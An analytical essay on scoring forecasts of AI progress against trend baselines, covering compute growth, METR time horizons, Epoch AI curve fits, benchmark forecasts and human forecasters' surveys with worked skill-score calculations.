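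Suppose a lab uses 1 unit of compute for pretraining and 0.1 for reinforcement learning. Pretraining then doubles every year while reinforcement learning grows tenfold. After three years, pretraining has grown 8-fold and the total has grown 98-fold, from 1.1 units to 108. A forecast of 30-fold growth is much too high for pretraining and much too low for the total, so the forecaster has to specify which one it is for. The total also can't be extrapolated far. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they couldn't keep scaling reinforcement learning at that rate.

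Running a finished model, called inference, also takes compute, and reasoning models use more of it on each problem. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Measures of training compute exclude inference compute, although it affects what models can do.

Chip sales are easier to track than training runs because tracking them doesn't depend on developers' disclosures. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the compute used in the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year and the computing power of chips sold kept growing 2.5-fold, the ratio between them would double every year and be 32 times as high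 after five years.

Labs can manage some of that by giving one run a larger share of their chips or by running it for longer. They can't do so indefinitely, so forecasters today have the same kind of evidence for an eventual slowdown as forecasters had in 2018. Anyone who predicts a slowdown should also have to beat a baseline that uses the growth in chip sales, because beating a fivefold trend may again turn out to be easy.

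### Separating compute errors from capability errors

A capability forecast can be wrong because compute grew at an unexpected rate or because each unit of compute produced an unexpected amount of capability. Cotra's model made both errors, and the second was much larger. *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a February 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, compares forecast and actual growth in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Cotra's model and a 2023 successor by Tom Davidson forecast 3.6-fold growth a year, but the actual figure was 10.7-fold. They forecast that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 3. On a log scale, underestimating algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the error in effective compute growth.

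Scoring the two parts separately requires a rule that links compute to capability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive one for METR's time horizon. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then in the long run

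growth of horizon = ε(1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where both growth rates are logarithmic. Here ε is the percentage gain in the horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms, and λ/β is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at 0.454 from two families of models, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. They cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. Together these give a multiplier of about 0.89.

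Call the multiplier k and the growth of compute x, with hats for the forecaster's values. The error then splits into two parts:

k̂x̂ − kx = k̂(x̂ − x) + (k̂ − k)x

Part of the error in a capability forecast comes from the compute assumption, and the rest comes from capability per unit of compute. To remove the first part, the scorer replaces the forecaster's compute growth with the actual growth, much as climate scientists did with greenhouse gases. The scorer must correct the baseline in the same way.

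For example, suppose compute has been growing fivefold a year and time horizons 3.4-fold, so the past k is ln 3.4 / ln 5 ≈ 0.76. A forecaster expects compute growth to continue but thinks k will be 0.9. Over the next two years, compute grows threefold a year and time horizons grow eightfold in total.

| | Growth predicted at the time | Growth predicted with actual compute |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | 11.6-fold | 5.3-fold |
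| Forecaster | 18.1-fold | 7.2-fold |
| Outcome | 8-fold | 8-fold |
| Forecaster's skill | −3.9 | 0.94 |

The forecast was poor and would have misled a reader who acted on it. But the forecaster's account of how compute turns into capability was much more accurate than the trend's, which the ordinary score doesn't show. Both scores are worth publishing, with the ordinary score used to measure how useful the forecast was.

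The same split helps to explain the recent speed-up in time horizons. In METR's revised data, time horizons have grown 6.9-fold a year since 2023, compared with 3.4-fold in the original estimate for 2019–2025. At a k of 0.76, training compute would have had to grow almost 13-fold a year to produce the faster rate, far above Epoch AI's range of fourfold to sixfold. Most of the error in a forecast of 3.4-fold growth would therefore be attributed to capability per unit of compute, which fits the arrival of reasoning models. This conclusion is tentative because Whitfill and colleagues' rule uses a company's total research compute, which may have grown faster than its largest training runs.

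Their evidence for the rule is also limited. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, a single slope relating compute to time horizon explains about 91% of the variation, or 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each model used its compute. But most of the horizons are inferred from other benchmarks, and the gains level off somewhat for the largest models. The rule also assumes that compute limits algorithmic progress, so it would fail if AI systems could speed up research without more compute.

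Data from 2019 to 2025 can't properly test Whitfill and colleagues' rule for predicting time horizons from compute, because both grew steadily and a plain time trend fits just as well. The rule and the trend would give different forecasts if compute growth slowed. Using OpenAI's own spending forecasts, Whitfill and colleagues project that it will slow from about 2028. Under their rule, this delays the first one-month time horizon from 2029 to 2033. Scoring that forecast will require knowing how much compute OpenAI actually used for research, which they reconstructed for past years from tax filings and outside estimates.

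## How well do statistical models beat the trend in AI capability?

Statistical models have beaten a straight-line trend in AI capability by a fair margin in hindcasts with short lead times. Most of the gain seems to come from measuring the trend better, or from allowing for a change that had already happened. No published test shows that a model can predict when the growth rate will change.

### Eight curves against a straight line

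The most thorough test is Epoch AI's April 2026 study of whether progress had sped up. It fitted eight curves to early data and checked how well each predicted later data. It used four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from individual mathematics questions, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code.

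| Curve | Formula for capability at time t | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Steady progress |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A change in both level and pace |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a break at a date picked from the data | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slight acceleration |
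| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Progress that compounds |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at time t₀ |

The time horizon is already on a log scale, so for that measure the exponential curve means that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

Epoch AI first fitted all eight curves to a short stretch of data, ending in January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. It measured their errors on the next observation and on all observations within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, with six months as the main test. Epoch AI then added one more observation and repeated the process. It ran the whole procedure under each of its four rules for choosing models.

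Treating reasoning models separately from the others gave the best predictions on the ECI, time horizons and mathematics. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the study couldn't establish a precise growth rate.

On WeirdML, the straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the benchmark gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup that recent training hasn't focused on. But there was only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change. The three measures on which progress did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

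### How much skill does that amount to?

The straight line is a persistence-of-trend baseline because it extends the average pace since the start of the data. The reasoning split therefore had positive skill on three of the four measures, and no curve had positive skill on WeirdML. The study ranks the curves in its text but gives their errors only in an interactive chart, so the text alone isn't enough to calculate skill scores. A curve with 70% of the line's root mean squared error, for example, would have a skill score of 1 − 0.7² = 0.51.

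The scores overstate what a forecaster could have achieved, because sorting models into "reasoning" and "other" uses knowledge gained after the break. In June 2024 nobody could have fitted a line to publicly released reasoning models, because there weren't any. By early 2025 there were a few, but a forecaster would still have had to guess that this was the distinction that mattered. Epoch AI acknowledges that the "reasoning" label covers several changes made within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer.

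The piecewise line is a fairer test of what a forecaster could have known, because any break is estimated using only the data in each window. It includes a break only if the better fit justifies the extra parameters. It predicted less well than the reasoning split on the three measures that sped up. The remaining five curves can't represent a slowdown, because Epoch AI constrained them to be straight or to bend upwards.

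The baseline is also weaker than it looks, because a line fitted to all the data adapts slowly when the pace changes and can pass well below the latest observation. Suppose the ECI rose by 6 points a year from March 2022 and by 14 points a year from September 2024, and in September 2025 a forecaster predicts the index six months ahead.

| Forecast | Error after six months | Skill against the fitted line |
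|---|---|---|
| Line fitted to all the data | 7.3 points too low | 0 |
| Random walk with drift, same data | 2.9 points too low | 0.85 |

The random walk uses no information about reasoning models and scores 0.85 just by starting from the latest value. None of Epoch AI's eight curves starts there. Some of the reasoning split's advantage may therefore come from getting the current level right, and comparing it with a random walk would show how much.

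### Six ways to predict a benchmark score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) published their forecast errors. They tested six methods on 38 language models and six benchmarks covering areas such as mathematics, science questions and following instructions. Each method started from either a model's release date or its training compute, adjusted for how efficiently the developer split that compute between model size and data.

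Two of the methods predicted the benchmark score directly with an S-shaped curve. The other four first predicted a general measure of capability with a straight line, then converted it into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve. That measure was either the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people pick the better of two models' answers, or the first principal component of the benchmark scores, a weighted combination that captures as much of the variation between models as possible.

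Pimpale and colleagues divided the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They tested each method on the second, third and fourth groups in turn, each time fitting it to all the earlier groups. They counted errors only for frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model, or no model with less compute, had outscored.

Direct extrapolation by date is the natural baseline. It fits an S-shaped curve over time, which is a straight line in log odds, so it assumes that the recent pace will continue on that scale. An error of 0.125 means 12.5 percentage points.

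| Method | Error | Approximate skill against direct extrapolation by date |
|---|---|---|
| Date → principal component → benchmark | 0.082 | 0.57 |
| Date → Elo → benchmark | 0.095 | 0.42 |
| Compute → principal component → benchmark | 0.105 | 0.29 |
| Compute → benchmark | 0.119 | 0.09 |
| Date → benchmark | 0.125 | 0 |
| Compute → Elo → benchmark | 0.197 | −1.5 |

A score of 0.57 is good, but the winning method, like the baseline, extends a straight line in time and doesn't predict any change in the pace of progress. It probably won because a combination of benchmarks is less noisy than a single one, and because the S-shaped curve can be fitted to all the models instead of just the few on the frontier. Since both methods are persistence-of-trend forecasts, the better one should have been the baseline. Against it, direct extrapolation by date would score −1.3.

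Compute was a less useful input than release date. Pimpale and colleagues suggest this is because the release date captures improvements in algorithms as well as growth in compute. The comparison isn't quite fair, because whether a model counts as frontier depends on which input is used, so date and compute may have been tested on different models. This problem doesn't affect the scores of 0.57 and 0.42, because both methods and the baseline use the date.

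The scores are also approximate because the published errors are root mean squared errors averaged over several tests, and methods with the same average can have different skill scores. Suppose the baseline's errors on two equally large tests were 0.05 and 0.20, which average 0.125. A method with errors of 0.082 on both would score 0.68. A method with errors of 0.004 and 0.160 has the same average but would score only 0.40.

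Some of the test windows were only two months long, and Pimpale and colleagues say they have little evidence about longer lead times. There were also few frontier models to test on. A method that wins over a few months may just estimate the current level better, as in the ECI example. That advantage matters less at longer lead times because errors in the growth rate accumulate.

### What happened by January 2026

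Pimpale and colleagues also forecast scores for January 2026, which is a better test because they couldn't have known the outcomes. They used the Elo method because almost all the leading models had Elo ratings. They forecast 87% on SWE-bench Verified (though one summary in the paper gives 85%) and 66% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition problems. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, they forecast 0.73, where 1 is the level of human experts.

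Epoch AI later collected the results for the end of 2025 in a review of a forecasting survey. The table uses its starting values, including the scores of o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024.

| Benchmark | Start of 2025 | Forecast | Outcome | Skill against no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 87% | 80.9% | 0.56 |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 82% | 0.88 |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.13 | 0.41 |

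All three forecasts were more accurate than a forecast of no change, but that baseline is easy to beat. The paper gives no separate trend forecast for comparison. The Elo method is itself a trend forecast, so the errors show how far progress departed from a steady pace. Progress was faster than the trend on Cybench and RE-Bench and slower on SWE-bench Verified.

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because they had fitted them almost entirely to models from before the rise of reasoning models. This may explain the miss on Cybench. The RE-Bench forecast assumed that testers put little effort into prompts and tools, but that effort can raise scores substantially. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the paper's simple setup and 62.2% with the best public one. The RE-Bench outcome also covers only five of the seven tasks, so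 the size of that miss is uncertain.

The SWE-bench forecast may have been too high because it assumed that models could reach 100%. In Epoch AI's own runs, all the models together had solved 87% of the problems. The forecast was that a single model would do as well as all of those models combined. The skill score also depends on the scale, falling from 0.56 to 0.21 if the errors are measured in log odds.

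The forecast of when models would match the human experts on RE-Bench did better in that its 95% interval, August 2025 to May 2033, included the outcome. Its central date, December 2026, was about a year too late. The interval was also almost eight years wide, which made it likely to include the outcome.

### METR's seven-month doubling

In March 2025, METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend gives a simple forecast that can now be scored. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a suitable starting point. It was released in February 2025 and has a horizon of about an hour in the revised data from METR (2026).

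A forecaster who gave more weight to recent progress could have used a faster rate from METR's original paper, which also reported that horizons had doubled every 143 days among models from 2024. The next table extends both rates from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with all times in hours.

| Model | Date | Measured horizon | Seven-month doubling | 143-day doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
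| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| Recent models | November 2026 | about 40 | 7.9 | 22 |

The last row comes from METR's newest update, by Kinniment and colleagues. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), they found that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, counted here as 40 hours.

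The 143-day and seven-month trends were both too low every time. The seven-month trend was much further off, and by November 2026 it was about five times too low. Over the four tests, the 143-day trend has a skill score of 0.76 against the seven-month trend. The seven-month trend was still far better than a forecast of no change, with a skill score of 0.77 against it.

These four tests amount to one long test because they share a starting point and their periods overlap. The last test contributes almost half of the baseline's squared error, and without it the score falls to 0.67.

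Measurement error is unlikely to explain the seven-month trend's miss. Starting from 106 minutes, the top of the confidence interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would raise the November 2026 forecast from 7.9 hours to only 14. Shortening the doubling time by 10% instead, a bigger change than any variation in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis produced, would raise it to only about 10 hours. The new measurements use harder tasks, and Faisal reports that most of their human completion times are estimates, so the 40-hour figure could easily be wrong by a large factor. But it would have to be five times too high for the forecast to be right.

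Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of human time, except for an easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. That stretch doesn't explain the faster growth either, because all these forecasts start above it.

The seven-month trend would have scored much better in late 2025. On METR's original tasks, GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 56, so the forecast was too low by a factor of only 1.4. METR described its measurements during 2025 as consistent with the historical rate. On the revised tasks, the same forecast was too low by a factor of 2.1.

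### Would a shorter window have been better?

The success of the 143-day trend suggests giving more weight to recent data, but that rate was uncertain. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, from August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A 185-day doubling time would have lowered the forecast for November 2026 from 22 hours to 11, and its skill against the seven-month trend on that test from 0.86 to 0.35.

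METR's January 2026 data allow another test. The table starts at Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours and extends the trend to 20 November 2026, when METR published its update, using the data's doubling times for three windows. It again takes 40 hours as the outcome.

| Doubling time | Forecast (hours) | Skill against the trend since 2019 | Skill if the model came out two months earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
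| 196 days, since 2019 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| 131 days, since 2023 | 36 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 89 days, since 2024 | 90 | −0.19 | 0.88 |

The trend since 2023 beat the long-run trend in both cases. The trend since 2024 either lost narrowly or won easily, depending on when the model behind the 40-hour figure came out. The ranking is very fragile, since a somewhat longer or shorter "work week" would also change it. The long-run forecast agrees with the one Cotra derived from the old rate.

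Faisal, citing the news outlet The Information, gives the latest doubling time as 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which lies between the two recent trends. The middle window did well here partly because it averaged a slower period with a faster one, as the ten-year window did for training compute. It may not do as well the next time the trend changes.

The official data are too limited to make the ranking more precise. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the older tasks, and Poleg's *The Task Horizon* dates the last record in that series to April 2026. Extending the comparison past that date requires joining the older series to the new one, so the result depends partly on how well the two match.

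### Is growth faster than exponential?

Under exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. Under super-exponential growth, each one takes less time than the last. If the first takes d months and each later one takes a fraction r of the previous one's time, then n doublings take

d(1 − r^n) / (1 − r) months

Suppose the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Three doublings then take 19 months instead of 21, a difference that the measurements could hardly detect. Ten doublings take 46 months instead of 70. At 46 months, the horizon has grown 1,024-fold, compared with about 91-fold on the exponential trend. At 70 months, the horizon becomes infinite under this formula. The choice between the two curves therefore greatly affects long-run forecasts, even though past data barely distinguish them.

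The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, originally gave exponential and super-exponential growth equal weight. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, argues that it is unreasonable to put more than about 5% on a super-exponential fit to METR's measurements. His argument applies to progress without a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

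An AI Futures author mostly agreed with Hilton about the data, and said that current evidence doesn't distinguish much between the two hypotheses. Their case for super-exponential growth is mainly conceptual. People who can finish long projects seem to rely on general skills that work at almost any length, such as planning and noticing mistakes. Once an AI has those skills, going from one-year to two-year tasks should be easier than going from one-hour to two-hour tasks. Hilton doubts that such skills let people do projects of any length.

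Another argument is that an AI better than humans at everything should have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. AI Futures doesn't rely on this argument, because METR's measure is based on an AI's own success rate, without comparing it to a human's. A superhuman AI could still fail half the time on extremely long tasks, which would make its horizon finite.

Hilton has also suggested a simple model in which exponential growth is natural. Treat a task as a set of n random difficulties, where n is proportional to its length, and suppose that the hardest one determines whether an AI succeeds. Give the AI an ability equal to the highest of m draws from the same distribution. The AI succeeds if the highest of all m + n draws is one of its own, which has probability

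m / (m + n)

This equals one half when n = m, so m corresponds to the time horizon. It is the same S-shaped curve in log task length that METR fits. The logarithm of m behaves like an Elo rating, and if ratings rise steadily, horizons grow exponentially. The model offers a reason why long tasks might keep getting harder at the same rate, but it doesn't prove that ratings will rise steadily. If the general skills in the AI Futures argument exist, the model is wrong about very long tasks.

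### What the measurements since then show

The first results were good evidence against the AI Futures curve, but weaker evidence against a super-exponential curve that starts more slowly. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported that GPT-5 had a horizon of 25 minutes at an 80% success rate. A commenter pointed out that the super-exponential line in *AI 2027* reached four hours by the end of 2025, almost ten times as long. Another noted that the scenario put SWE-bench scores at 85% by the end of August, when the best actual score was about 75%.

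Super-exponential growth predicts the later time horizons better than the plain 143-day trend, but a single switch to faster exponential growth fits them at least as well. If each doubling in the 143-day trend from February 2025 takes 10% less time than the last, the forecast for November 2026 rises from 22 hours to 47, and the skill score against the plain trend is 0.45 over the four tests above. A constant doubling time of 120 days does better still, coming within a factor of about 1.6 of all four measurements, though it was picked with hindsight and so doesn't count as a successful forecast. In Epoch AI's study, two straight lines also predicted better than the smoothly accelerating curves.

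More recent evidence concerns the feedback loop that Hilton set aside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up research at the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI, and calculates that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

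If those estimates are right, AI Futures was right to expect acceleration, though this doesn't show that Hilton was wrong about growth without the feedback loop. The range is too wide to score a forecast with any confidence. Measured against the old trend, a forecast that the pace would double would score 1 if it did, 0.75 if the pace tripled, and −4.4 if it rose by only 30%. Outsiders can't narrow the range much, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations.

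A separate objection, from Naam (2026) in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is that all these curves describe the wrong thing. Naam compared them with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from the ECI and METR's measure were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario were more than 100 times as long as either company's figure.

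A constant gap wouldn't affect a skill score calculated on a log scale. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trends implied. The data cover only four months at one company, and they cover messier work than METR's tasks. If the difference in growth lasts, though, a model could keep beating the trend in METR's time horizon while badly overestimating the growth in the work that AI can do for its users.

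## Have human forecasters of AI beaten the trend?

Human forecasters have easily beaten a forecast of no change in AI, but there is little evidence that they can beat a forecast that the trend will continue. In the one study that compared people with both baselines, they did worse than the trend, although many of the questions weren't about AI. On AI questions alone, whether people beat the trend depends on the benchmark and on the growth rate that the baseline extends.

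### A tournament that included the trend

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 collected forecasts from 169 people. Some were experts on threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the forecasts on 38 of the 172 questions, those with known outcomes by 2025. It compared the participants with two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

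Individual forecasters beat neither the no-change algorithm nor the trend algorithm. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but it didn't beat the trend algorithm.

The result is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because the 38 questions also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons and clean energy. The Institute explains that the algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. AI benchmark scores change quickly. On three benchmarks and the question of when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but extrapolating the trend might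 have underestimated it too.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI experts, acknowledged that political experts had done worse than crude extrapolation. It argued that AI experts could do better because progress in areas such as computer vision had been regular enough for them to exploit. But experts who do well only by exploiting those trends will tie with the persisting-trend baseline.

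### The 2025 survey

In an AI Digest survey around the end of 2024, 421 people predicted where AI would be a year later. Epoch AI reports that 73% of them claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. They were probably better informed than most people. They were also more bullish, as half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

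The table gives their median forecasts for five benchmarks. OSWorld tests simple computer tasks, and the other four appeared in earlier sections. The last column scores each median against the statistical forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues, which in effect extended the trend in Elo ratings.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Skill against no change | Skill against the Elo trend |
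|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.997 | 0.99 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.40 | −0.35 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.82 | −0.56 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.93 | no trend forecast |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.998 | no trend forecast |

The respondents beat a no-change forecast every time. They lost to the Elo trend twice, by a few percentage points each time, and beat it once, by a wide margin, on RE-Bench. That win is less impressive than its skill score of 0.99 suggests, because the statistical forecast assumed little effort on prompts and tools.

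A more direct baseline would extend each benchmark's own past scores, but the survey's data are too sparse. Cybench and OSWorld have only one earlier score each. FrontierMath has two, 2% and then 24% when OpenAI announced o3, but they came about a month apart. Extending that gain in a straight line would have put the score above 100% by the following spring.

The big miss was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Only a few dozen respondents explained their answers. Epoch AI found that some had stressed how hard the benchmark was without extrapolating its trend. Others expected labs to avoid reporting high scores because skill at cybersecurity competitions makes a model look dangerous. A trend baseline would avoid the first mistake. A forecaster who judged the models' abilities correctly could still make the second, because it concerns what labs would report.

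On SWE-bench Verified, the respondents made the opposite error. Several argued that benchmark scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve, and so forecast nearly 90%. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and finds the outcome slightly puzzling.

The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. The median forecast was about 30% below the outcome among people who answered before o3 and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards, so the combined median fell in between. The starting score also came from OpenAI's own test, while Epoch AI's best result for o3 was about 18.7%.

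### A revenue trend with two starting points

Epoch AI found the forecasters' error on revenue the most striking. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Annualised revenue is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

A trend forecast needs a past growth rate, which people disagreed about. Many respondents used twofold or threefold growth a year. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that other sources had put growth at threefold to fourfold. The starting level was also uncertain. The survey gave $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but Epoch AI's later figure for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of that year was $6.4 billion. The next table scores the $16 billion forecast on a log scale.

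| Past growth a year | Trend from $4.7 billion | Median's skill | Trend from $6.4 billion | Median's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | $9.4 billion | 0.70 | $12.8 billion | 0.45 |
| 3-fold | $14.1 billion | 0.30 | $19.2 billion | −0.95 |
| 4-fold | $18.8 billion | −0.78 | $25.6 billion | −13 |

Assuming threefold growth, the respondents were more accurate than the trend extended from the figure they saw, but less accurate than the trend extended from the corrected figure. The first comparison is the fair test of the forecasters because it gives the baseline the same data they had. All six trend forecasts were too low as well. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold from the corrected figure, faster than any of the rates people had been extending.

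Respondents were also too sure of their revenue forecasts. They could give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome, but only 58% of the revenue ranges did. For the five benchmarks, the share ran from 70% to 87%, close to the intended 80%.

### What the Metaculus crowd beat

Metaculus, a website where thousands of people forecast events, analysed its own record on AI after a critic described some of it as near chance. It scored forecasts on 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 questions that asked for a number or a date.

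For the first kind, it used the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The crowd scored 0.207. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the crowd's skill was 1 − 0.207/0.25 ≈ 0.17. A second version of the forecast, which gives more weight to forecasters with good records, had a skill of 0.27.

For the numerical questions, Metaculus used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole range of probabilities with the outcome. Lower is again better. The crowd scored 0.096, and a uniform distribution, which treats every value in the question's allowed range as equally likely, scored 0.172. This gives the crowd a skill score of about 0.44 relative to the uniform distribution.

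These results show that the crowd was not guessing, but neither baseline uses past data. For example, if a quantity has doubled every year for a decade and a question allows answers from no growth to tenfold growth, the uniform distribution, unlike a trend line, does not take the doubling into account.

The CRPS of a single-number forecast with no uncertainty is its absolute error as a share of the question's range, so a bare trend line would have tied with the crowd if it had missed by an average of 9.6% of the range. That accuracy seems achievable on many questions, though nobody appears to have checked. The crowd had an advantage, since Metaculus averaged its score over the whole time each question was open, and later forecasts could use newer information.

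The 50% baseline, by contrast, is weak because it ignores how often the events happen. If only 20% of them happened, a forecaster who said 20% every time would have scored 0.16 and beaten both versions of the Metaculus forecast. Forecasters don't know that share in advance, but they can estimate it from earlier questions.

Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-maker that had commissioned a set of AI questions from Metaculus in 2019, examined the 69 with clear outcomes. About 70% of the forecasts beat a uniform distribution. Progress on benchmarks was faster than the crowd expected, while computing power and the number of research papers grew more slowly than it expected. These errors offset each other, so the forecasts as a whole showed no sign of bias in either direction. The computing questions are a poor guide to AI because some were about supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations.

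### Accuracy, bias and skill

Reviews of AI forecasts often report that a group "underestimated progress" and stop there. That describes bias, the average of the errors with their signs. Accuracy depends on the size of the errors whichever way they point, and skill compares that size with the baseline's. The first two are linked by

MSE = bias² + variance of the errors

so a forecaster with no bias can still be very inaccurate.

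On the four survey benchmarks that have percentage scores, the median forecast's errors were +7.1, −20, −12.6 and −0.7 points. They average −6.6, so the respondents were biased low. The squared bias accounts for 43 of the mean squared error of 152, so adding 6.6 points to every forecast would have removed only 28% of the squared error. The rest came from misjudging which benchmarks would move fastest.

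A group whose forecasts are consistently too low can still beat the trend. Suppose the group is 10 points too low on every question, while the trend is alternately 20 points too high and 20 points too low. The trend has no bias, but its mean squared error is 400 against the group's 100, so the group's skill score is 0.75. Cotra overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark in the survey and still placed third, although she was ranked against other people, not the trend.

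The forecasting contests that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023 are mainly evidence about forecasters' bias. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI experts and superforecasters both expected too little progress on benchmarks such as MATH. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, meaning that their probabilities best matched how often events happened. Superforecasters on another platform, Hypermind, underestimated progress the most. Machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, but superforecasters still expected too little progress. These results help in choosing whom to ask, but they don't show whether any group beat the trend, because a trend forecast could have ranked anywhere among them.

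### Todd's review of 18 months

Todd (2026) makes the widest recent comparison of groups in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders promised in six months took six to 18 months. Many of the formal forecasts come from the LEAP panel, which follows experts, superforecasters and the public for three years (Forecasting Research Institute, *Introducing LEAP*).

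Todd joined that panel in August 2025 and forecast that the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 would be 32%. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

A capability index gives a better baseline trend than FrontierMath's own history, which in August 2025 was still mostly o3's jump. In January 2026, Cotra noted that one such index, the ECI, stood at 154 and was growing by 15.5 points a year, and that a value of 169 corresponded to roughly 85% on FrontierMath. If that trend continued, the FrontierMath score would reach about 85% by the end of 2026. Against that baseline, Todd's forecast has a skill of −46 in percentage points, or −11 in log odds. The comparison is unfair because the trend had five more months of data, but the extra data alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

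On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, Todd forecast a score of 23% by the end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year before then. Most panellists had forecast a lower score. They also disagreed widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* shows that a quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% on the hard problems by 2030. Without dated earlier scores, there is no trend to compare these forecasts with.

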